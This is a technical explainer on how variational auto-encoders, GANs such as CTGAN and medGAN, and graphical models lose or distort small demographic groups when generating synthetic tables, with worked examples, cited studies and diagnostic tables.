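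Suppose 1% of the people in a table belong to a group that has no column of its own, such as recent immigrants in a loan file. The code either marks them fully or not at all, and the mark does not affect how well the decoder reconstructs everyone else. The average divergence cannot be smaller than the information that the codes carry about the records. A full mark therefore costs at least

−0.01 ln 0.01 − 0.99 ln 0.99 = 0.056 nats per record

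If the mark improves reconstruction by 5 nats for each member, the average gain over all records is 0.05 nats, and the bound is higher when the code ignores the group, even though 5 nats would make each member's record about 150 times as probable. At 6 nats the average gain is 0.06, so marking the group raises the bound if the encoder keeps the penalty for doing so close to its minimum. For example, suppose the decoder gives a member's true answer in some column a probability of 5% without the mark and nearly 100% with it. That column gains 3 nats, so two such columns are just enough to make marking the group raise the bound.

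Analysts often multiply the divergence by a weight, which raises or lowers the penalty for storing information in the latent code. The table gives how much encoding group membership must improve reconstruction before it reduces the total loss.

| Group's share | Minimum cost per record | Improvement needed per member, weight 1 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 nats | 3.3 nats | 13.0 nats |
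| 1% | 0.056 nats | 5.6 nats | 22.4 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.008 nats | 7.9 nats | 31.6 nats |

A smaller group needs a larger improvement per member, although the requirement grows slowly. A heavier weight makes much more difference.

Marking a group is more likely to be worthwhile if the table has a column for it. At a weight of 1, reconstructing that column correctly offsets the minimum penalty exactly, so any improvement in reconstructing other columns makes the mark worthwhile. At a weight of 4, it offsets only a quarter of the penalty, and for a 1% group, better reconstruction of the other columns would have to offset the remaining 16.8 nats per member. Real networks can also mark a group partially, and training can get stuck in a collapsed state even when a better one exists.

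The decoder's assumed noise has a similar effect. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that a VAE without non-linear layers keeps a direction in the data only if the variance along it exceeds the noise variance that the decoder assumes. In the two-column example used for PCA, the overall variances were 3.7 and 1.8. If the analyst fixes the noise variance at 2, the VAE ignores column two even when the code has two numbers. Group B then loses the column that holds 9 of its 10 units of variance. Weighting the divergence acts like multiplying the noise variance by that weight, so a weight of 2 with a noise variance of 1 also removes column two. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the network must learn the noise level during training to make full use of its code. TVAE learns it for numerical columns.

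### Averages and gaps

When different records share a code, the decoder outputs a compromise between them. Suppose members of A earn 30,000, members of B earn 10,000, and nine in ten records with a given code come from A. The single income with the smallest squared error is 28,000, which is close to A's income but is not earned by anyone in either group. TVAE avoids some of these in-between values because it first selects a peak in the income distribution and then a position around that peak. But it would select A's peak nine times in ten, regardless of which group it had generated in the group column.

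Categories can disappear in the same way. If B's usual answer has a probability of 10% at a shared code, drawing at random keeps it in about a tenth of the records, while always taking the most probable answer removes it. In *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the most probable category when generating health records with a VAE.

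A group can also be encoded well but in a region that random codes rarely reach. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) explains that the divergence term acts on each record's cloud separately and does not directly control the distribution the clouds form together. Suppose the encoder puts all of group B, a tenth of the records, at values above 2.5 in a one-number code. Only 0.6% of draws from the prior fall there, so a synthetic table of 10,000 applicants would contain about 60 from group B instead of 1,000.

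The prior also produces codes that no real record uses. In a test on artificial data with three clusters, *eXact-Prior Variational Autoencoder (X-VAE)* (2026) found that a standard VAE generated records in the gaps between clusters. In a table about people, such records could combine attributes in a way found in neither group.

A heavier divergence weight closes the gaps. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) reports a serious mismatch between codes and prior at low weights and almost none at very high weights. But heavy weights also make the code fail to represent small groups. The behavioural cloning paper found a similar conflict. The model with the usual divergence penalty had the smallest gap in quality between real and random codes, but fewer of its real codes decoded to valid behaviour than under a looser penalty.

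### Settings and symptoms

Code length matters less in a variational auto-encoder than in an ordinary one. A code that is too short gives different records similar codes, but TVAE's code has 128 numbers, more than the number of columns in many tables, and training can leave most of them unused. Lengthening such a code will not restore a group lost because of the divergence term. Analysts should first try several divergence weights and compare the results by group.

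The analyst can also give the group label to both the encoder and the decoder as a condition, then set each group's share directly by choosing how many records to generate for it. The code no longer has to record the group, but it must still record how the variables are related within each group. Dang (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, proves for linear models that correlation between the condition and the output is one cause of posterior collapse. If the code collapsed in the loan example, the model would produce the same table as one whose code recorded only the group, and the lender would again refuse everyone in group B.

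| Problem | What appears in the synthetic table | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The code ignores the group's structure | B's columns may look right one at a time, but relations between them are weak or copied from A | Lower divergence weight, learned noise, more B records in each training step |
| Unlike records share a code | B's values drift towards A's, and rare categories shrink or vanish | The same changes, a longer code if it is short, random draws instead of the most probable category |
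| Random codes miss the group | Too few B records, or implausible combinations | Group label as a condition, higher divergence weight, a prior fitted to the codes |

The analyst can encode and decode real members of B to tell the last problem from the other two. If these reconstructions are good but the generated records are poor, the code contains the group's structure and the problem is how the analyst draws new codes.

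The usual warning signs may not reveal collapse that affects only one group. *λ-VAE* (2026) recommends watching whether the encoder's standard deviation for each code number approaches 1, which happens before the mean approaches 0. But this check describes the code as a whole, and a number that is active for A may carry nothing useful about B.

### Tests of VAE output by group

Most of the recent tests on tabular data compare outcomes, such as fraud and non-fraud, rather than demographic groups. The same mechanism applies to any small set of records, but demographic groups may differ less sharply from the majority than fraudulent payments do.

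Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, found that the records TVAE generated from random codes for a payments dataset were overwhelmingly from the majority class. Requesting records from each class separately fixed this imbalance. However, the timing and bursts of the synthetic fraudulent payments still differed from the real data, by on average 24.4 times the distance between two random halves of the real data. Part of this gap arises because TVAE generates each row independently, so it can't reproduce some patterns across a customer's payments, whatever the code contains.

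*CTTVAE* (Devic, Gierschendorf and Garson, 2026) compares synthetic with real data for the minority and majority classes in six tables, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. TVAE's average distance from the real data was 0.272 for the minority class and 0.135 for the majority. Small samples give noisier distances, so some of this gap would probably appear even with a perfect generator. A diffusion model had a similar ratio between the classes, but its distances were much smaller, at 0.069 and 0.030.

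The loss also affected classifiers trained on the synthetic data. Devic and colleagues measured performance on the minority class with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. On records of machine failures, the score was 0.790 after training on real data and 0.189 after training on TVAE's output. On credit card fraud, the scores were much closer, at 0.893 and 0.838.

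Xu, Skoularidou and colleagues had found a much larger loss on credit card fraud in 2019, from 0.720 with real data to 0.098 with TVAE. They used about 284,000 rows, while Devic and colleagues kept every fraud case but removed majority rows to leave about 50,000. This gave fraud a larger share of the table, which should make it easier for the code to retain. Devic and colleagues also tuned the generator and used a different classifier, so the larger share may explain only part of the improvement.

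Devic and colleagues' own method starts from a newer VAE and makes two changes. It pulls codes of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and it shows the network more minority-class records during training. Each change alone raised the minority-class F1 score by about 0.03 on average, and both together raised it by 0.048, with almost no change for the majority class. The method also generates new codes by interpolating between those of real records in a class, so it does not need samples from the prior to fall near that class's codes. They say that a demographic group could replace the outcome class, but they did not test this.

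Some tests find little or no loss caused by the VAE. *Enhancing Early Prediction of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Through Data Augmentation* reports that TVAE's average error in the correlations between columns was 0.0325 for all patients and 0.0421 for those with the disease. Kim and colleagues generated records from those of 5,831 Koreans, using a 32-number code and a divergence weight of only 0.01. A classifier trained on the VAE's records found none of the stroke cases in the test data, but neither did one trained on the real records. The whole dataset had only 48 stroke cases, so this result is weak evidence about the generator.

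*Are generative models fair?* examines the effect of skin tone, using photographs of skin conditions. The researchers trained VAEs on 1,668 images that were all of lighter skin, all of darker skin or half of each, and repeated the experiment ten times. Each group's reconstruction error fell as its share of the training images rose, but with equal shares the error was still higher for darker skin. The mix of diseases differed between the groups, so skin tone may not be the only cause of this gap. The encoder's standard deviations were about the same for both groups, so they did not indicate the gap. The experiment measured only reconstructions of real photographs, and images generated from random codes could have further errors.

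## Generating records with a generative adversarial network

A VAE is trained to reconstruct every real record, so each member of group B affects the loss directly. In a GAN, the generator (here meaning only the network that makes the records) never receives a real record. It learns only from a second network, the discriminator, which compares the generator's output with real data. If the discriminator does not detect that a group is missing, nothing else in the standard objective pushes the generator to produce that group again.

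### The two-player objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator G turns random numbers z into a record G(z), and the discriminator D outputs the probability that a record is real. Both networks act on the same quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

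The first term averages over real records x and the second over generated ones. D raises the total by giving real records probabilities near 1 and generated records probabilities near 0. G lowers it by making records that D classifies as real. In each round of training, the computer draws a batch of real records and a batch of generated ones, adjusts D slightly, and then adjusts G slightly to raise the probabilities that D gives to generated records.

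Early in training, D easily distinguishes G's output from real records, so D(G(z)) is close to zero. The function log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat in that region, so the gradients for training G are small. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained G to maximise log D(G(z)), which is steep there.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D*(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

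where p_real and p_gen are the probabilities of record x in the real and generated data. In the loan table, 3.2% of applicants belong to B, have a steady job and repay. If the generator produces this combination only 0.8% of the time, the best discriminator rates such a record as 80% likely to be real (3.2 / 4.0). At the correct frequency, the rating would be 50%.

With this discriminator in place, the objective equals

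−log 4 + 2 × JSD(p_real, p_gen)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions is the average of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from an equal mixture of the two. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, when they have no records in common. An ideal GAN would therefore reproduce every group exactly. *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* (2025) points out that this result requires a rich enough class of discriminators. The result also assumes that training finds the optimum.

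### The cost of leaving out a group

Suppose the generator drops a group that makes up 1% of the real records and is otherwise perfect. A half-and-half mixture of real and generated records then contains 0.5% from that group and 99.5% from everyone else.

real from mixture: 0.01 ln(0.01/0.005) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.995) = 0.0019

generated from mixture: ln(1/0.995) = 0.0050

JSD = (0.0019 + 0.0050) / 2 = 0.0035 nats

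This is 0.5% of the maximum. Even the best discriminator would correctly classify only 50.5% of an equal mix of real and generated records.

Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the VAE, minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real distribution from the model's. If the model never produces a group that makes up 1% of the real records, this divergence includes the term 0.01 ln(0.01/0), which is infinite. The contrast with the GAN's objective is much weaker when the generator produces even a few records from the group.

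| Share of records the generator gives a 1% group | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Divergence that maximum likelihood minimises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0004 | 0.0019 |
| 0.1% | 0.0021 | 0.014 |
| 0% | 0.0035 | infinite |

Maximum likelihood keeps a model from losing a group entirely, but shrinking the group to a tenth of its size lowers the model's average log-likelihood by only 0.014 nats.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) attributes the loss of variety in GAN output to the training procedure. Goodfellow once thought that the divergence GANs minimise explained why their images were sharp and VAE images blurry, but the tutorial gives two reasons to doubt that it explains lost variety. GANs adapted to minimise the maximum-likelihood divergence still produced only a few kinds of output, and GANs often produce fewer kinds than the Jensen–Shannon divergence would favour. The calculation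 still shows how weak the signal is when a small group is missing. In a batch of 500 real records, about five come from a 1% group, and the discriminator must learn from those five that the generated records leave the group out.

In practice, a VAE rarely incurs the infinite penalty, because its decoder rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. The penalty also does not stop the decoder from blurring the relations within a group. A VAE is therefore more likely to keep some of a group's records but get their structure wrong, while a GAN can lose the group completely.

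### Mode collapse

A GAN has mode collapse when it fails to produce some kinds of record that the real data contain. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "mode drop" and uses "mode collapse" only for a generator that turns different random inputs into the same record. The two often occur together, but a generator can make varied records for one group and none for another.

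Mode collapse occurs because the discriminator rates each record separately, so the rating does not depend on what else the generator makes. If the discriminator stopped learning, the generator's best response would be to turn every random input into the one record with the highest rating. In practice, the discriminator soon learns to reject that record, and the generator moves to another. The tutorial describes GANs that cycle this way without ever covering all the data at once, and notes that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common.

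*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) formally defines mode collapse. A generator has (ε, δ)-mode collapse if some set of records has a probability of at least δ in the real data and at most ε in the generated data. If a group makes up 1% of the real data and the generator never produces it, then δ = 0.01 and ε = 0. This counts as mild collapse because the definition measures severity by the share of records affected.

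Packing is a remedy for generators that drop groups. It shows the discriminator several records at once, all real or all generated, because a missing group is easier to notice across several records than in one. For example, one generator might drop a group that makes up 1% of the real records, while another produces half of the possible records 51% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of records, is 0.01 in both cases. With packs of ten, it rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096 for the missing group but only to about 0.025 for the other error. Packing therefore increases the penalty for dropping a group relative to the penalty for the other error.

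A discriminator with limited capacity can also fail to detect a lack of variety. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, cite a proof that a GAN can nearly optimize its objective while producing only a limited number of distinct images, roughly proportional to the discriminator's size. They used the birthday paradox to test real GANs. If a batch of s images has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator probably produces only about s² distinct images. For one common GAN trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, batches of about 400 had an even chance of containing a duplicate, which suggests about 160,000 distinct faces.

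Results by class matter more for small groups than overall results do. In one test, a GAN was trained on ten classes of image with 6,000 examples each. Duplicates became likely in batches of 500 for aeroplanes and deer, but in batches of only 50 for cars and frogs. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of about 250,000 distinct aeroplanes and only 2,500 distinct cars. Equal numbers of training records therefore do not guarantee equal variety. VAE images were too blurry for the test to be conclusive.

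### The Wasserstein version

The Jensen–Shannon divergence also doesn't show how far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap. If all real incomes were 30,000 and all generated incomes were 20,000, it would be 0.693, and it would still be 0.693 if the generated incomes rose to 29,000. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Here it would fall from 10,000 to 1,000, which would guide the generator towards the real data.

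A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, which gives each record a score instead of a probability. The distance equals the largest possible gap between the average scores of real and generated records, provided that the critic's slope never exceeds 1. Without that limit, the critic could widen the gap indefinitely by multiplying all its scores. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, enforce the limit approximately with a gradient penalty. The critic minimises

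E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] + λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

Here x̂ is a random point on the line between a real and a generated record, and ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the critic's slope there. The experiments used λ = 10 and five critic updates for each generator update. Of 200 randomly chosen network designs, 198 reached a modest image-quality score with this objective, compared with 111 under the original one.

The Wasserstein distance depends on how different a missing group is from the records that replace it. Suppose the generator replaces a 1% group with records that lie 5 units away. This adds 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 to the distance, as much as shifting everyone's records by 0.05 units. Dropping a very unusual group therefore increases the distance more than dropping an equally large group that resembles the majority, but a small error in everyone's records can still increase it more than the loss of a whole group.

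The new objective does not prevent mode collapse either. Lin and colleagues trained small Wasserstein GANs with the gradient penalty on images that combined three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The GANs produced an average of 314 combinations without packing, 928 with packs of two and 966 with packs of four.

### CTGAN

Xu and colleagues published CTGAN, a GAN for tables, in the same 2019 paper as TVAE. CTGAN uses the Wasserstein objective with gradient penalty, and its critic scores records in packs of ten. The rest of its design handles rare categories and numerical columns whose distributions have several peaks.

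CTGAN represents numerical values by peak and position, as TVAE does. This step, mode-specific normalisation, fits a mixture of normal distributions to each column, which usually gives one "mode" for each peak. A value's position within its mode is

position = (value − mode's mean) / (4 × mode's standard deviation)

If one mode of the income column has a mean of 30,000 and a standard deviation of 5,000, CTGAN represents an income of 32,000 as that mode plus a position of 0.1, which is the distance from the mean divided by four standard deviations. When a value could belong to several modes, CTGAN picks one at random according to their probabilities. A small group whose incomes form a separate peak may have the advantage of its own mode, unless the mixture absorbs that peak into a larger one. Zhao, Kunar and colleagues (2021), in *CTAB-GAN*, found that CTGAN lost some of the smaller peaks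 in the weekly working hours of Americans.

CTGAN handles rare categories by specifying a value for the generator to produce. A conditional vector lists every value of every categorical column and marks one, such as "group = B". The generator receives this vector along with random numbers. It could still produce a different value, so its loss includes a penalty equal to the cross-entropy between the specified value and the probabilities it outputs for that column. If B is specified and the generator gives it a probability of 20%, the penalty is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. At 90%, the penalty is 0.11.

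Training-by-sampling decides which requests to make. CTGAN picks a categorical column at random, with equal chances for all columns. It then picks a value in that column with probability proportional to the logarithm of its frequency, and draws a real record with that value for the critic to compare with the generated one. Suppose a column in a table of 10,000 rows has a 99/1 split. The rare value then has a probability of

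ln 100 / (ln 100 + ln 9,900) = 4.61 / (4.61 + 9.20) = 0.33

Once CTGAN has picked the column, it requests the rare value about a third of the time instead of 1%. When it generates the final table, it requests values at their original frequencies, which should restore the correct shares.

The benefit shrinks as the number of columns grows, because CTGAN picks each column less often. With 20 categorical columns, it picks the group column 5% of the time. If the other columns are unrelated to the group, the overall share of training records from a 1% group is 0.05 × 33% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.6%.

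Xu and colleagues justified this design by the imbalance in their test data, where one category covered more than 90% of the rows in 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns. However, 928 of the 1,048 columns were black-or-white pixels from images of handwritten digits. At least 516 of the 636 imbalanced columns must therefore have been pixels, which makes the figure weak evidence of imbalance in tables about people.

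They also removed parts of CTGAN and measured how well classifiers trained on its output performed. Sampling requests by ordinary frequency instead of its logarithm lowered the average score by 17.8 percentage points, and removing the conditional vector as well lowered it by 36.5. On credit card fraud, the F1 score fell to zero without training-by-sampling. Replacing mode-specific normalisation with simple rescaling lowered the average by 25.7 points, while removing the packs of ten raised it by 1.75. Packing may therefore matter less once the generator has a conditional vector, although it could still affect small groups in ways that the average scores don't show.

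According to *Tabular GANs for uneven distribution* (2020), later GANs for tables have generally kept CTGAN's preprocessing and focused on stable training and varied output.

### Why intersections remain unprotected

Each request in CTGAN specifies one value in one column. Suppose a table has 10,000 people, of whom half are women, 10% are Black and 10% are over 75, and these attributes are unrelated, so 50 people are Black women over 75. If the request is for a Black person, the generator can return a man or a younger woman without penalty, and if it is for someone over 75, the generator can return a white woman or a Black man. The generator can therefore satisfy every request and reproduce the share of every category without producing any Black women over 75.

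The sampling helps a little, because a request for Black people or for older people draws real records from a smaller pool. If sex, race and age were the only categorical columns, the share of older Black women among the training records would rise from 0.5% to 1.6%. With 17 more columns unrelated to these three, it would rise to only 0.7%. Otherwise, only the critic can detect that the combination is missing.

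*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) also notes that CTGAN can miss complex interactions because it conditions on one attribute at a time. CTAB-GAN extends the conditional vector to the peaks of numerical columns, so it can condition on a typical income as well as a category, but the vector still marks only one value in one column. Zhao and colleagues also added a classifier that penalises records whose label does not fit their other values. This can discourage impossible combinations, but it does not make the generator produce every possible one.

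An analyst who knows which intersections matter can merge the columns before training. Sex, race and age become a single column with eight categories, one of which is "Black woman over 75". When CTGAN picks that column, it requests this category about 8% of the time, and the penalty applies to the whole combination. But each added attribute multiplies the number of categories, and the generator still has only 50 real people to learn from.

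### medGAN and HealthGAN

Health records often consist of hundreds of yes-or-no entries, one for each diagnosis or drug. A GAN has difficulty producing these directly because its generator learns from the effect of tiny changes in its output, and an entry that can only be 0 or 1 cannot change slightly. *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Choi, Biswal and colleagues, 2017) introduced medGAN, which solved this by adding an auto-encoder. *MedEqualizer* (2025) describes medGAN as one of the earliest generators designed for such records.

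Choi and colleagues first train the auto-encoder on real records. The GAN's generator then learns to produce codes, and the decoder turns each code into a record with values between 0 and 1. The discriminator compares these decoded records with real ones, and its feedback adjusts both the generator and the decoder. Finally, medGAN rounds every value to 0 or 1. Rounding can remove a rare diagnosis, just as always taking the most probable category can in a VAE.

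To counter mode collapse, medGAN gives the discriminator the average of the whole batch along with each record. For a yes-or-no diagnosis column, this average is the share of patients with the diagnosis. Choi and colleagues used batches of 1,000, so a diagnosis with a 1% share appears about ten times in a real batch, and the discriminator can easily detect its absence from generated batches. But like CTGAN's conditional vector, the averages describe one column at a time, so they cannot show that a combination of values is missing.

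In tests on the records of 258,559 patients, medGAN reproduced the frequencies of individual entries well, while a VAE was weaker on rare ones. Choi and colleagues also asked a doctor to rate 50 real and 50 generated records. Most of the generated records looked realistic, but a few contained both male and female conditions, such as prostate cancer and menopausal disorders. Yan and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for combinations known to be impossible. The penalty works for cases like prostate cancer in women, but nobody can list in advance every relation that holds within a small group.

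HealthGAN applies the Wasserstein objective with gradient penalty to records whose columns the analyst has first converted to numbers. It does not use medGAN's auto-encoder. HealthGAN reproduced the sleep patterns of older people poorly.

Analysts can also lose small groups while preparing the data. Yan and colleagues say that GANs cannot accurately learn very rare diagnoses and recommend removing them or merging them into broader categories. They removed those found in fewer than 5 in 100,000 patients. If a disease occurs mainly in one small ethnic group, this step could keep it out of the synthetic data however well the GAN works.

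### Race and sex in generated faces

The most prominent research on minority groups lost from GAN output uses photographs of faces. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2022, and diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs for making images.

The first studies found that GANs amplified imbalances. *Imagining an Engineer* (2018) describes a GAN trained on photographs of engineering researchers at American universities. Human annotators judged 67% of the training faces to have white skin, compared with 86% of the generated ones. Feminine features were also rarer in the generated faces. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, reported that GANs trained on engineering faculty produced minority faces less often and at lower quality. GANs that edited existing photographs lightened the skin of non-white people and made women's features more masculine.

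Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, tested a newer GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA, and found no such amplification. They trained it on three sets of 12,000 faces in which 20%, 50% or 80% were Black and the rest white. They also examined a version trained on FFHQ, a standard collection of 70,000 faces. Annotators judged 4% of a sample from FFHQ to be Black. In all four cases, the racial shares of the generated faces matched the training data within the margin of error. However, a sample of 1,000 contained only about 40 Black faces, so the FFHQ test could have missed a fall from 4% to 3%. The earlier studies used different GANs and photographs, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

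Truncated sampling did remove the minority. People who generate faces often pull each code towards the average code, because typical codes give cleaner images:

new code = average + ψ × (code − average)

Truncation leaves the code unchanged at ψ = 1 and produces the same average face every time at ψ = 0. When Maluleke and colleagues set ψ to 0.5, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ model fell from 4% to 0%. The effect depended on which group was larger, and in the model trained on 80% Black faces, truncation made Black faces even more common.

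To see why the loss is so steep, suppose the code is one normally distributed number and a 4% group occupies the values above 1.75. At ψ = 0.5, only an original code above 3.5 still lands in that region, which happens about twice in 10,000 draws. At ψ = 0.75, the group's share is about 1%. Real face codes have hundreds of numbers, but any group far from the average has the same problem. The same would happen with tabular data if an analyst shrank the random inputs to get more typical records.

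The findings on quality are harder to interpret because annotators preferred generated white faces to generated Black ones, but also preferred real white faces to real Black ones. White faces looked best when the model was trained mostly on white faces, while the quality of Black faces hardly changed with their share of the training data. The usual automatic quality score was nearly the same for all three models (5.60, 5.63 and 5.68), so it would not have revealed these differences.

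*Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a later model in the same series. The discriminator systematically gave lower scores to faces of certain races, and the study concluded that this did not merely reflect the training data. In theory, a perfect discriminator would give such faces low scores only if the generator made them too often. If the scores are low for another reason, they push the generator away from faces it should produce.

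### Choosing settings and recognising failure

For a table about people, the analyst should include the group column among the categorical columns, merge it with other columns if particular intersections of groups matter, and sample the requested categories by log frequency. The Wasserstein objective with gradient penalty is a reasonable default because it trains more reliably. Larger batches give the critic more members of a small group to learn from. Packing adds little overhead and may help, though the evidence is stronger for images than for tables. The analyst should avoid truncation when the table has to represent everyone.

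Training length is harder to choose. Yan and colleagues warn that a lower training loss does not reliably mean better synthetic data, and that training for too long can make the data worse. They recommend training the GAN several times from scratch and testing its output at several points in each run. The analyst should run these tests separately for each group, since the checkpoint with the best average result may be one at which a small group has temporarily disappeared from the output.

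| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A group or category never appears | Mode collapse, rounding, or removal during preparation | Conditional vector, log-frequency sampling, random draws instead of rounding |
| The group has the right number of records, but many are nearly identical | The generator turns different random inputs into the same record | Packing, a larger critic, another training run |
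| Every column looks right, but an intersection is missing | Each request covers only one column | A merged column for that intersection |
| The group's share rises and falls between checkpoints | The two networks are cycling | Wasserstein objective, more checkpoints, more runs |
| Records combine values that cannot occur together | The generator has not learned how the columns are related | A penalty for known impossible combinations |

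Some of these signs can also occur by chance. A perfect generator would omit a group with three members in 10,000 records from about 5% of synthetic tables of that size, but it would almost never omit a group with 50. Duplicates are also normal in a table with few columns, so the analyst should compare the number of duplicates with that in an equally large sample of real records from the same group.

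## Choosing a generator and deciding whether to train one per group

Two generators with the same average quality can differ greatly in how well they reproduce a small group, so an analyst should compare what each group loses. Andrey and colleagues build their definition of disparate impact on this comparison. A generator has no disparate impact if, for every pair of groups j and k,

| (Sₖ − Rₖ) − (Sⱼ − Rⱼ) | ≤ τ

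Here Rₖ is the utility of the real data for group k, Sₖ is the utility of the synthetic data that replace them, and τ is the largest difference the user will tolerate. Both utilities are measured on real test records from the group. Utility can be the performance of a classifier trained on the data, or how close the data are to the group's real records.

In the loan example, a classifier that uses group and job and is trained on the real table has an AUROC of 0.72 in group A and 0.79 in group B. If it is trained instead on the synthetic table in which B's jobs and repayments are unrelated, its AUROC stays at 0.72 in A but falls to 0.50 in B, so the disparity is 0.29. The disparity excludes the original difference between 0.72 and 0.79 because the generator did not cause it.

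### Why one group loses more

Andrey and colleagues studied graphical models. These generators link selected columns directly, count how often the values of linked columns occur together, and draw records that match the counts. Researchers know exactly which relations each model can represent, so they can trace the causes of an error more easily.

One cause is a model that is too simple for a group's distribution. MST, one of the generators in the study, links columns in a tree (a network without loops). The loan table fits the tree group–job–repayment because people with the same job status repay at the same rate in both groups. If only 60% of B's job holders repaid, however, repayment would depend on group and job together, which a tree cannot represent. With the same tree, MST would give all job holders their overall repayment rate of 78.9%, which is 1.1 percentage points too low for A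 and 18.9 too high for B. Andrey and colleagues call this an approximation error, and more records would not remove it.

Too few records cause estimation errors. In the original table, the repayment rate of job holders is estimated from 7,200 people in A and 400 in B, so its standard error is about 0.5 percentage points in A and 2 in B. A group whose members vary more also needs more records for the same precision.

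The search for links can also pick the wrong ones, even when the generator could represent the right structure. Some of these programs add links one at a time, each time adding the one that most improves the overall fit. A link that matters only in a small group barely improves that fit, so the program may leave it out. Noise added for privacy makes both the counts and the search less reliable.

To separate the effects of group size and complexity, Andrey and colleagues constructed artificial populations with six yes-or-no columns, one of which recorded group membership, and drew 40,000 records from each population. The disadvantaged group made up either 50% or 10% of the population, and the relations among its columns were either about as complex as the other group's or clearly more complex. When the disadvantaged group made up 10%, every method reproduced it less well than the majority.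 Even when the groups were equally large, MST nearly always reproduced the simpler group better.

The two disadvantages, small size and complexity, also reinforced each other. AIM, a generator that reproduces the joint counts of small sets of columns, had no disparate impact from complexity alone when it ran without privacy noise. Yet its disparity was larger for a small, complex group than for a small, simple one. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the majority's records led AIM to a structure too simple for the minority.

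### One model per group

Training a separate model for each group prevents the majority from determining the minority's structure. The analyst counts the people in each group, fits a model to each group's records, uses the counts to decide how many synthetic records to draw from each model, and joins the results. The disadvantage is that each model can learn only from its own group's records. If job holders repay at 80% in both groups, a shared model can estimate that rate from 7,600 people, but B's own model has only 400.

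In the artificial populations, training a separate model for each group usually reduced the disparity. A small, complex group then fared about as well as a small, simple one, which suggests that the remaining disparity came from having few records.

Andrey and colleagues also tested both approaches on nearly 490,000 records from the American Community Survey, a US government survey. They defined four groups by sex and race, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. For every pair of columns, they measured the total variation distance between each group's real and synthetic tables. They also trained classifiers to predict income level and recorded how much AUROC fell when synthetic data replaced real data. The figures below are multiplied by 100 and come from a loose privacy setting (epsilon 100), which adds little noise. PrivBayes is a graphical model that samples each column's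 value based on the values of a few other columns.

| Generator and group | Distance, shared model | Distance, separate models | AUROC loss, shared model | AUROC loss, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, white men | 2.70 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| AIM, white women | 3.08 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.63 |
| AIM, Black men | 11.04 | 2.92 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| AIM, Black women | 11.11 | 2.63 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
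| PrivBayes, white men | 3.93 | 3.16 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| PrivBayes, white women | 4.42 | 3.55 | 1.89 | 1.12 |
| PrivBayes, Black men | 14.31 | 6.90 | 2.18 | 3.41 |
| PrivBayes, Black women | 13.74 | 6.07 | 2.28 | 2.82 |

With a shared AIM model, the distance was about 3 for the white groups and 11 for the Black groups. An average weighted by group size, about 3.6, would hide this difference. Small samples increase the distance by chance, but this probably explains no more than about 3 of the 11, since separate models brought the distance below 3. Privacy noise is not the main explanation either, because the distance for Black men was 12.03 when AIM ran without noise.

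Training separate AIM models reduced both distance and AUROC loss for all four groups. With PrivBayes, separate models halved the distance for Black men but raised their AUROC loss from 2.18 to 3.41. The trade-off was larger with MST at the same privacy setting, where the distance for Black men fell from 16.00 to 6.94 but their AUROC loss rose from 7.98 to 16.28.

The two measures can disagree because the distance weights every pair of columns equally, while a classifier relies on the relations that predict income. Apart from sex and race, the survey table had ten columns, which form 45 pairs, and only nine of those include income. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the shared model captured some relations that the separate models missed, and that these were more useful for prediction.

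The loan table shows how this can happen. Suppose a shared generator gives group B the overall share of job holders, 76%, instead of its own 40%, but keeps the correct repayment rates of 80% with a job and 20% without. Its table of jobs and repayments for B is then at a distance of 36 from the real one. A separate model might get both columns right, with 40% holding steady jobs and 44% repaying, but lose the link between them. Its table would be closer to the real one, at a distance of 28.8. Yet a classifier trained on the shared generator's table would still have an AUROC of 0.79 for real applicants from B, while one trained on the separate model's table would do no better than chance.

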